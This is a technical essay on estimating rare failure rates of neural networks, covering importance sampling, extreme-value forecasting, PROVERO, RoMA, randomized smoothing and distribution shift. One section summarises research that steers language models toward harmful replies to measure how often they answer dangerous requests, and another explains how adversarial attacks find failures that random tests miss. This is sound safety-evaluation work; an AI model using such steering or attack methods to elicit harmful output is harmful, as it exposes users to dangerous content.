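If engineers have some idea where failures occur, they can sample those inputs more often than they occur in use and then correct for it. This is importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in use and Q(x) its probability in the test, and let h(x) be 1 if the network fails on x and 0 otherwise. After k draws from Q, the estimated failure rate is

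p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Each failure counts in proportion to P/Q, so a failure that the test made 1,000 times as common counts for one thousandth as much. The estimate equals the true rate on average because multiplying by P/Q cancels the extra sampling.

Suppose the road-sign network fails only when low sun shines through a dirty lens onto a faded sign. This combination makes up one photograph in 100,000, and the network misreads 10% of these photographs, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. The engineers take 1,000 photographs, all in these conditions, and find about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimate is

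(1/1,000) × 100 × (1/100,000) = 1/1,000,000

The count of failures has a standard deviation of 9.5, so the estimate is accurate to within about 10%. Random sampling from ordinary recordings would also need about 100 failures for this precision, which would take about 100 million photographs.

The calculation is the same as weighting the cells of a designed experiment, so it also requires knowing how often each condition occurs in use. If the bad conditions really occur in one photograph in 50,000, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and a larger test won't correct the error.

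The engineers also have to include every kind of input on which the network fails. Suppose the network also misreads every sign with a certain sticker, and these signs appear in another 10 in a million photographs. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. If the engineers never photograph a sign with the sticker, they still estimate one in a million, with a margin of error of about 10%, and they can't tell from their data that the estimate is 11 times too low.

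Mathematically, Q must be above zero wherever a failure can occur. The engineers can meet this requirement by drawing a tenth of their photographs from ordinary recordings, but this helps little in practice. With 1,000 photographs, they have about a 0.1% chance of including a sticker. If they do, that single failure has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 1%. The estimate is right on average, but it is almost always much too low and very occasionally far too high. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that designing a good Q generally requires the information about failures that the test is supposed to provide.

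### Rare outputs of language models

Importance sampling suits language models well in one respect. When a model writes a reply, it gives a probability for each piece of text it could write next, so anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate P for a whole reply by multiplying the probabilities of the pieces it contains.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request. They first asked five openly available models each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next piece of text, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests.

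To find these rare replies with fewer runs, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model. They recorded the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, calculated the average difference, and added a multiple of it to the model's activity while it was writing. The unsafe version gives harmful replies much more often, and Q is the probability it assigns to a reply. If the two versions differ too much, the weights P/Q vary wildly, so the researchers mixed the unsafe version's probabilities with the original's and could also switch back to the original after the first few words.

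The estimates matched those from the 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a harm probability of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison can't check estimates of much lower probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary replies would usually contain no harmful ones. Another program judged which replies were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would seem to produce at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples.

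The estimates also apply only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

Other researchers sample over questions instead of replies. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested three language models on school mathematics problems with numbers that a program could change. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%. A small share of the problems caused most of the failures, and the researchers found these problems with the cross-entropy method, which starts with a broad sample, shifts the sampling probabilities towards the problems that the model got wrong, and repeats. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling, and it revealed large differences between models with indistinguishable scores on ordinary benchmarks. The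 failure rates are for problems made by filling numbers into fixed templates, which suit the method because a program can generate any number of such problems and compute the right answers.

If failures vary in severity, testers can approach the worst ones in steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to excessively long replies. Suppose 10% of prompts produce replies of more than 500 words. A program makes small random changes to these prompts and keeps only the changes that still produce more than 500 words. Perhaps 10% of the resulting prompts produce replies of more than 1,000 words, and the program starts again from those. After four such steps, it has reached replies with a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, without waiting for them to appear in a random sample.

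Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 runs for such an estimate, and used only the models' replies, so they could also test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses realistic conversations but can't measure such rare behaviour precisely. Eshra and colleagues can measure it more precisely, but their prompts are strings of word pieces that a program derives from random numbers. They describe the resulting probabilities as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

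### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Even when no query in a test produces a harmful reply, some queries are more likely to produce one than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each query produces a given behaviour and extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, they can calculate its probability from the model's output probabilities without waiting for the sentence to appear.

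In an invented example, one query in 100 has a probability of at least e⁻¹⁶ (about one in nine million) of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least e⁻⁸ (about one in 3,000). The exponent halves from 16 to 8 as the number of queries grows tenfold. If this continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about e⁻², or 13.5%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful replies, but its results could still be used to predict a serious risk for a model that receives 100,000.

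Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. The forecast for a larger number of queries comes from putting the new n into the equation and solving for ψ. Extreme value theory, which describes the highest values in large samples, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions but not all.

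They tried this on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated a hundredfold, from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, this share was 72%. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

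Schwarzer and Niekum explain this pattern by showing that fitting a line to the highest few scores overestimates risk on average, even when the scores follow the assumed shape, and that this holds for almost any practical size of test. Overestimating risk is the safer error, but the method can underestimate risk when a kind of failure is missing from the test. Suppose a model almost always gives a harmful reply to one unusual type of query, which makes up 1 in 5,000. A test with 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of these, and the other scores contain no evidence of them. In use, 100,000 queries will include about 20 of them.

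The sticker example in importance sampling had the same gap, and here too the remedy requires knowledge from outside the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that forecasts about it become more accurate. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. The training compared forecasts from small sets of prompts with results from larger ones and adjusted the model to reduce the difference. At first, models often became more predictable by getting worse, so the researchers blocked any adjustment that would increase a risk. The method then improved the forecasts without harming the model's performance on its main task. But the researchers had built the rare type of failure into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for types nobody has thought of.

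### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

Proofs can remove part of this uncertainty, because they also cover inputs nobody has imagined. If engineers can prove that a system never fails on most of the inputs it will receive, they only need to test a sample of the rest.

Suppose a proof covers all but one millionth of the probability. The engineers draw inputs from the remainder, in the proportions in which they occur in use, and see no failures in 3,000 runs. The failure rate within the remainder is then below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so the overall failure rate is below

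(1/1,000,000) × (1/1,000) = 1/1,000,000,000

Without the proof, this would take three billion clean runs.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents DiSE, a tool that automatically combines the two methods for ordinary programs. In the paper's example, a safety monitor receives a number and always reports that all is well if the number is below 50. One proof covers all these inputs, which make up 99.43% of the total. For the remaining 0.57%, the monitor checks a condition too complicated for the proof tool. DiSE therefore samples only numbers of 50 or more, where each run provides about 175 times as much information as a run on a random input. In experiments on programs with rare failures in a few regions, DiSE needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

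The tool calculates the probability of each region exactly, but only if the inputs vary independently and their probabilities are known. Dusk and a dirty lens, for example, would not vary independently. Engineers who don't know the distribution can use recorded inputs to estimate the probability of the remainder, meaning all inputs outside the proven region. The recordings don't need correct answers, because engineers only check whether each input falls in the proven region. If all of 3.7 million independent recordings do, the probability of the remainder is below one in a million with 97.5% confidence. About 3,700 runs in the remainder without a failure then show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate there is below 1 in 1,000. Together, the two limits put the overall probability of failure below one in a billion with 95% confidence.

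For the road-sign network, existing proofs cover only tiny changes to one photograph, and a new photograph from the road will almost never be that close to an earlier one. Nearly all the probability therefore lies outside the proven region, so the proofs hardly reduce the number of test runs needed. Combining proof with sampling is more promising for networks with only a few inputs, such as those for gauging fuel or avoiding collisions between aircraft, because a proof may cover a large part of the operating domain.

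## Sampling the neighbourhood of one input

Formal verification can sometimes determine whether any small change to a photograph makes a network misread it, but it is slow on large networks and needs their parameters. Sampling works on any network that testers can run, but it gives a weaker result. If the network reads one photograph of a stop sign correctly, sampling estimates the share of slightly altered versions that the network also reads correctly.

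The engineers first choose a perturbation set, which is the collection of permitted changes, and a distribution over it. Suppose every colour value may change by up to 2 levels, and a computer picks each change independently from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The local probabilistic robustness of a network f at the photograph x is then

P(f(x + e) = f(x))

where e is the random change. One minus this probability is an ordinary failure rate, with an input distribution that surrounds a single photograph, so the bounds for a held-out test set apply, and 299 correct readings in a row again put it below 1% with 95% confidence. The draws are independent because a computer makes them, and nobody has to label the new images, because such small changes leave the sign the same.

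The choice of distribution is harder to justify. Independent changes to 2,700 colour values look like faint static and nearly cancel out, so the average brightness almost never moves by more than 0.1 levels. Darkening the whole photograph by 2 levels is also a permitted change, but no sample of realistic size will include anything like it. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers rarely know the distribution of real disturbances, and that a badly chosen one can understate the risk.

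They therefore search for the distribution that gives the lowest robustness. If a network withstands 99.9% of random static but only 70% of darkened versions, the lowest value is 70% or less. If any distribution were allowed, the search could put all the probability on one failing image, and the result would be zero whenever such an image exists. Their program searches only among mixtures of bell curves. On several image classifiers, it found lower robustness than tests with the usual kinds of noise did. It can miss a worse distribution, so its result may be too high.

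### PROVERO

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a program that decides whether the share of altered versions of an input that fail is below a threshold. The user sets the threshold, a tolerance and a permitted probability of error. With a threshold of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and an error probability of 1%, PROVERO must be at least 99% likely to answer "yes" if the true share is 10% or less, and "no" if it is above 10.1%. Either answer is acceptable if the share is between 10% and 10.1%.

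Estimating the share to this precision by the simplest method takes 55 million samples. PROVERO tries easier comparisons first:

1. It compares a share of 0 with one of 10%. If the sample clearly favours the low value, it answers "yes" and stops.
2. It compares 10.1% with 100%. If the sample clearly favours the high value, it answers "no" and stops.
3. Otherwise it halves both gaps, comparing 5% with 10% and 10.1% with 55%, and continues in this way.
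4. Once both gaps have shrunk to the tolerance, it compares 10% with 10.1%.

Comparing a share a with a larger share b takes

(√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)² × ln(1/δ′)

samples. Here δ′ is the total permitted error probability divided by the largest possible number of comparisons, so the union bound keeps the total at 1%. Comparing 10.1% with 55% takes about 100 samples, 5% with 10% about 2,000, and 10% with 10.1% more than 7 million. The last comparison is necessary only when the true share is close to the threshold. In an example with a true share of 30%, PROVERO answers "no" after 4,246 samples.

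On small digit classifiers, with a threshold of 0.01% and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples on average, 687 times fewer than the simplest method. But the exact binomial calculation gives a fixed plan with the same guarantees that needs only 10,600 samples and answers "yes" if at most four fail. With these settings, a "yes" rules out only failing shares above 0.11%, 11 times the threshold.

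PROVERO's main advantage over proof is that network size hardly matters. It gave a definite answer in more than 98% of cases on five large ImageNet classifiers, taking at most 2,000 seconds per image. ERAN, then a leading proof tool, timed out on all five.

### Estimating rare failures from near misses

Counting takes many samples when failures are rare. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, try to avoid this by extrapolating from near misses. A classifier gives each possible answer a confidence score, and the scores add up to 1. Their method, also called RoMA, has four steps:

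1. Run the network on, say, 1,000 altered versions of the photograph.
2. For each version, record the highest confidence score of any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, replace each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to bring the scores as close to a bell curve as possible, and test again. If they fail the second test too, report no result.
4. Calculate how much of the fitted curve lies above a confidence threshold, such as 0.6.

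For one image, the scores had an average of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the robustness is about 96%. RoMA does not count wrong answers with confidence below the threshold, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. For a system without such a warning, this figure overstates robustness.

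On a CIFAR-10 classifier, fewer than 13% of the images produced bell-shaped scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA gave a result for 90%. The average failing share ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. These averages leave out the 10% of images without a result, which may be more fragile than the rest.

The extrapolation is RoMA's weak point. If the threshold lies 3.7 standard deviations above the average, RoMA's estimate of the failing share is about 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain no failures at that rate, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data. If one altered version in 1,000 triggers an unusual and confident mistake, while the others follow the curve exactly, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none of these mistakes. In that case the scores pass the test, and the estimate is about a tenth of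 the true share.

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with an exact method that divides the input region into pieces and checks each one. The two methods agreed to within one percentage point on six small artificial networks. But these networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs, and failures that common can be estimated simply by counting them in 10,000 samples, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. The comparison therefore shows little about rare failures. Levy and colleagues also tried both methods on five networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but the exact method hadn't finished any of them after 24 hours, so RoMA's figures of 97% to 99% remain unchecked.

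Newer tools may make that check possible. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) compute guaranteed bounds on such probabilities. Their method took an average of 21 seconds for a robustness problem on aircraft-collision networks.

In the same study, Levy, Ashrov and Katz applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a small language model, trained to judge whether a film review is positive. When the program swapped words for similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of the 1,821 sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When it introduced single-letter typos, the scores failed the test for a bell curve even after the transformation. The researchers then ran every possible typo and found that the exact robustness was 94.61% and 93.84%, close to the sampled figures of 94.44% and 93.94%. Sampling worked without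 the bell curve here because 5 to 6% of typos caused a failure, so a modest sample contained many failures.

### Why attackers find failures that samples miss

A network can correctly classify billions of randomly changed copies of an image and still fail on one that an attacker finds in seconds. Random sampling measures how much of the perturbation set fails, but an attacker needs only one failing point and usually searches for it by calculating which direction of change lowers the score for the right answer fastest.

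A simple classifier shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it multiplies each of the 2,700 colour values by +1 or −1, adds up the results, and answers "stop" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a stop sign has a total of 1,000. An attacker who knows which values are multiplied by +1 and which by −1 can bring the total to zero by changing 500 of them by 2 levels each, always in the direction that lowers the total. Random changes of up to 2 levels to all 2,700 values mostly cancel out. The resulting change in the total has a standard deviation of only 73, so it would have to be almost 14 standard deviations from the average to bring the total to zero, which has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

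As the number of colour values increases, the attacker's total effect grows in proportion to that number, but the effect of random changes grows only with its square root. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that such a gap exists for simple classifiers with many inputs. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports the same pattern in experiments on standard datasets, where models withstood large random changes but small deliberate ones caused errors. Adding random noise during training didn't solve the problem, and with many inputs the slight gain in robustness didn't seem worth the loss of accuracy.

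The failing share can still help to compare networks. Baluta, Chua and colleagues used PROVERO to find the largest size of change at which the failing share stays very small. Across images, this size had an average correlation of about 0.85 with the smallest change that each of two standard attacks needed to cause a failure. The correlation was much weaker for some networks, at 0.58 and 0.49 for one ImageNet classifier, and each figure comes from only 25 images. The researchers also warn that the two measures can rank networks differently, because one network may have a few failing images very close to the photograph but fewer failing images overall than another.

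### Randomized smoothing

Testers who are willing to change the classifier can use random samples to get a guarantee against attackers. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The other copies then outvote those that land in small failing regions. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

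Suppose the original network answers "stop" on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then answers "stop" for every image within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from the photograph. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a share p of a bell curve lies below, so for p = 99% it is 2.33. If the engineers also have an upper limit q on the share of the runner-up answer, they can use the more general formula R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which may give a larger radius.

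Changing the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The proof is based on the worst case, a network whose votes for "stop" fall fastest as the cloud moves. This network has a flat boundary at right angles to the cloud's path, with "stop" on the near side and another answer beyond it. A share p of the original cloud is on the near side, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original centre. Until the centre reaches the boundary, more than half the cloud is still on the "stop" side. Every other network with the same p keeps at least as many votes for "stop".

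Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower limit on p. If all 100,000 give that answer and the permitted probability of error is 0.001, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives R = 3.8σ. If they used a million copies and all gave that answer, R would rise only to 4.3σ.

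This is enough to support the claim that changing every colour value of a stop-sign photograph by up to 2 levels never alters the answer. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the largest such change is a distance of (2/255) × √2,700, or 0.41. With σ = 0.25, the engineers need a lower limit on p of about 95%. They would then have a guarantee for all 10¹⁸⁸⁷ images without examining the network's parameters.

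But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the car has to run the network on many noisy copies of every photograph it takes. The noise also lowers accuracy. A σ of 0.25 corresponds to 64 of the 256 colour levels, and the original network needs training on noisy images to classify them well. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with this σ was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on 44%, and on 12% it was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds. The permitted error applies to each photograph separately, so up to ten in every 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

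Later researchers have reduced the loss of accuracy by removing noise from the input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images, do this particularly well. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that these models estimate the added noise inaccurately, trained the classifier to tolerate the resulting distortions, and achieved the best guaranteed accuracy so far on three standard image benchmarks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses diffusion models and lets the amount of noise vary between inputs.

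### From one photograph to others

A result for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't carry over to another. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) deals with this by averaging RoMA's results over 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, though all the airplane images showed a single type of aircraft.

The error margin was 5 percentage points, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst classes. The researchers calculated that the probability of an error this large was below 0.16%, but they relied on the doubtful assumption that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average. They estimated the standard deviation from the same 100 images. Without that assumption, scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful limit on the probability with only 100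 images. If one cat photograph in 200 is extremely fragile, a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case the assumed range will be much too narrow.

An average also doesn't show how much robustness varies between photographs. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead record a critical value for each image, which is the largest change up to which a proof tool can show that the network's answer stays right. They find it by trying several sizes of change at once and narrowing the range as the tool returns proofs and counterexamples. The critical values for many images form a robustness distribution. For 11 of 12 simple networks that read handwritten digits, this distribution was consistent with a log-normal shape, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve.

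They found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images in any of the 12 networks. This suggests that robustness proved around available images is representative of robustness around new images from the same source. But the distributions could still differ, and the comparison covers only images that the networks classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 and German road signs, proofs took too long to give precise distributions, and the distributions for most networks trained to resist attacks weren't log-normal. Engineers therefore can't predict how many photographs are fragile for a road-sign network by assuming a log-normal distribution.

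### A proposed safety certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes using RoMA and gRoMA to certify AI systems before release. Levy and Perl argue that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require developers to control risk but give neither a number for acceptable risk nor a way to measure it. In their procedure, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then calculates an upper limit on the system's failure probability, and the system passes if this limit is no higher than the acceptable probability.

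Levy and Perl argue that engineers can't derive the acceptable probability from the system's behaviour and that developers mustn't set it. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility. They call for public deliberation followed by international technical standards. This is the best part of the proposal, because it makes someone accountable for the number and lets outsiders repeat the test. But they want regulators and developers to define the range of disturbances together, and developers benefit from a narrow range. The authority would also have to fix the distribution of disturbances within the range, because a developer could otherwise pass by sampling mostly mild ones.

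The measurement stage is much weaker. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic braking system and the aviation limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, but they report no measurements. RoMA estimates a probability per altered image, not per hour. If the system processes ten images a second and any misreading counts as a failure, the hourly limit allows about three failures in 10¹⁴ images. Even without this conversion, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. At a billion samples a second, this would take more than 70 years.

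RoMA's extrapolation avoids such numbers only by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve where there is no data. If the scores don't follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they do and declaring the rest uncertified. This lets test results influence what the test covers, which undermines the rule that the authority fixes the range in advance. They cite RoMA's agreement with exact counts as support and say it includes aircraft-collision networks, although the exact method never finished on those. They acknowledge that a sample can miss a narrow but catastrophic failing region, and that the certificate doesn't cover attackers or conditions outside the agreed range.

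gRoMA also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. The road-sign network misreads 1.2% of ordinary photographs, but none of these mistakes would count against it.

An authority could keep the public threshold but replace the measurement with a count of failures. For each trial, testers would draw a new labelled photograph from the operating domain, apply one random disturbance, and check the network's answer. As with the Sizewell B protection system, about 4,600 trials without a failure would give 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, in this case for disturbed photographs. This limit is far weaker than one in a billion, but it covers photographs that the network misreads even without a disturbance, and it does not assume a bell curve.

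## When inputs in use differ from the test inputs

Suppose the country in the road-sign example introduces a new design for its speed limit signs. Two versions of the network give identical answers on all 10,000 test photographs, but one reads the new design correctly and the other mistakes it for a no-entry sign. Both have 120 failures and the same interval of 1.00% to 1.43%, so we can't use these results to calculate which version reads the new design correctly.

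A random sample gives evidence about untested photographs from the same recordings, because a network that failed on many of them would probably have failed on more of the sample too. It gives no such evidence about photographs that the recordings couldn't have contained, so any claim about those needs an added assumption, either about how far the new conditions differ from the old or about how the network behaves in them. For the same reason, black-box tests can't rule out behaviour that only a rare hidden input triggers.

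### How far the failure rate can move

The simplest assumption limits the total variation distance between the distribution in use, P, and the distribution of the test, Q. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all sets A

The inputs on which the network fails form one such set, so the failure rate can't change by more than this distance. If the rate in the test is 1.2% and the distance is 0.02, the rate in use is at most 3.2%. The distance would be 0.02 if the new signs made up 2% of next year's photographs and everything else kept its proportions. A network that misread all the new signs would fail on 0.98 × 1.2% + 2%, or 3.18%, of the photographs, just under the bound. Adding the distance to the upper confidence limit of 1.43% gives 3.43%. The calculation assumes that the right answer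 for each photograph stays the same.

Engineers rarely know the distance. They can calculate it for a short list of conditions by comparing how often each one occurs. But two samples of 10,000 photographs from the same recordings may have no images in common, and two collections of user requests may share hardly any sentences. Comparing such samples directly would suggest a distance near 1 even if nothing had changed. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input values, which is 2,700 for the road-sign network.

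A lower limit on the distance is easier to get. The engineers can train a second classifier to tell old photographs from new ones. If it is right 60% of the time on a large set of photographs it wasn't trained on, half old and half new, the distance is at least about 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. But a safety claim needs an upper limit, and this method can't give one, because a classifier that fails to tell the photographs apart may just be a poor classifier.

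The distance can also be large for harmless reasons. If a new camera prints the date in the corner of every photograph, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any failure rate, even if the corner doesn't affect the network's output.

### Reweighting the test photographs

If the engineers know what has changed, they can correct for it. As in importance sampling, they multiply each result by the density ratio P(x)/Q(x), which is how many times more common the input x is in use than in the test. Suppose dusk makes up 10% of the test and 50% of use:

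| | Share of test | Share of use | Weight | Test photographs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Dusk | 10% | 50% | 5 | 1,000 | 30 |

After weighting, the 90 failures by day count as 50 and the 30 at dusk count as 150, for a total of 200 in 10,000, or 2.0%. The total variation distance is 0.4, so the previous bound on the rate would have been 41.2%. Weighting gives a far more useful answer because it assumes that dusk photographs in use are like those in the test, and likewise for day photographs.

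The estimate is less precise than 10,000 photographs from use would give, because it depends heavily on the 1,000 taken at dusk. The effective sample size measures this loss. For weights w, it is

(Σw)² / Σw²

Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 27,800, so by this rule of thumb the 10,000 photographs give an estimate about as precise as 3,600 photographs from use would. The rule assumes that results vary equally in both conditions. But failures are more common in the heavily weighted photographs, so the standard error is 0.27 percentage points, about what 2,600 photographs from use would give.

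The loss compounds when several conditions change. If three independent conditions each shifted as much as the lighting, the 10,000 photographs would provide only as much information as about 470 new ones. Nobody can write down the ratios for whole images, but the classifier that separates old photographs from new ones can estimate them. If it trained on equal numbers of both and gives a photograph a probability c of being new, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). Any error in c carries over into the estimated failure rate. A date printed on the photographs would make the ratios useless, because the classifier could separate old from new by the date alone.

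As with the stickers in importance sampling, weighting the test results cannot show how the network performs under a condition that is missing from the test. Suppose the test has no photographs taken at dusk, and the network fails on 1% of those taken by day. If half the photographs in use are taken at dusk and half by day, the network's failure rate in use could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50.5%. The engineers have to photograph signs at dusk, justify an assumption about how the network performs then, or take dusk out of the operating domain.

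### Networks with equal scores

Ordinary training produces pairs of networks like the two versions at the start of this section. Training starts from random parameters, so repeating it on the same data gives a different network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks with equally good held-out scores. Some of these networks may work well under new conditions and others may not, and we can't tell which from their scores.

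In one experiment, researchers trained an ImageNet classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across networks. On strongly pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on altered ones. Two of the networks typically disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

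The same thing happened with medical images. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Their results differed more on this camera than on the standard test set. The probabilities from two versions were almost equally reliable for the four camera types in the training data, but not for the new one.

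Other failures come from a pattern in the training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Using the ink improves the score on such photographs, so retraining on them would probably produce the same fault every time. In an underspecified procedure, a faulty network and a sound one fit the data equally well, so which one the company gets depends on chance. Evidence about how an earlier version behaved in new conditions therefore may not apply to a retrained version, even if both have the same test score.

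Larger language models seem to differ less from one training run to another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different random starts gave to the next piece of text. The models first became more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models became alike again faster, and the smallest never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, so the models differ most on the words for which an ordinary test has the least data.

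A company could train many networks and keep the one that best withstands small changes to its inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether such a network keeps its lead on a second test set. Networks' robustness on the two sets was strongly correlated for handwritten digits, but the correlation was as low as 31.1% for a dataset called Mars Frost, so the best network on one set may have been largely lucky.

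Another option is to run several networks and withhold the answer when they disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that this made medical predictions less arbitrary and more accurate. This method can't catch a fault that all the networks share, such as relying on ink. Testers can also look for inputs on which two candidate networks disagree, since only those inputs can help them choose between the two. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes this for models of cause and effect by defining the smallest stress test that decides between two candidates.

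### Accuracy that falls in step

Other experiments suggest that performance in new conditions is quite predictable. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the pattern from the ImageNet replication, where accuracy on the old and new test sets rose together, to more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift. They converted each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the same function that appears in the radius for randomized smoothing, and found that the results often lay close to a straight line:

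Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) = a Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b

The line explained 99.5% of the variation for 1,060 models tested on a new version of CIFAR-10, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite photographs from later years. Models trained with old and new methods, on small and large training sets, and for short and long runs mostly fell on the same line.

With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a road-sign network with 98.8% accuracy in the test would have about 96.1% in the new conditions, and one with 95% would have about 87.4%. To find a and b, the engineers need to test several networks on labelled photographs from the new conditions. They can then predict the accuracy of later networks in those conditions from the ordinary test alone.

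This is consistent with the results on underspecification. The line describes networks whose accuracies cover a wide range, so it can fit very well overall and still be little help in distinguishing 50 networks that all score 76%. A company choosing between its last few candidates is usually comparing networks with similar scores.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on new ones disappears. In one task, networks look for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was absent from the training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one.

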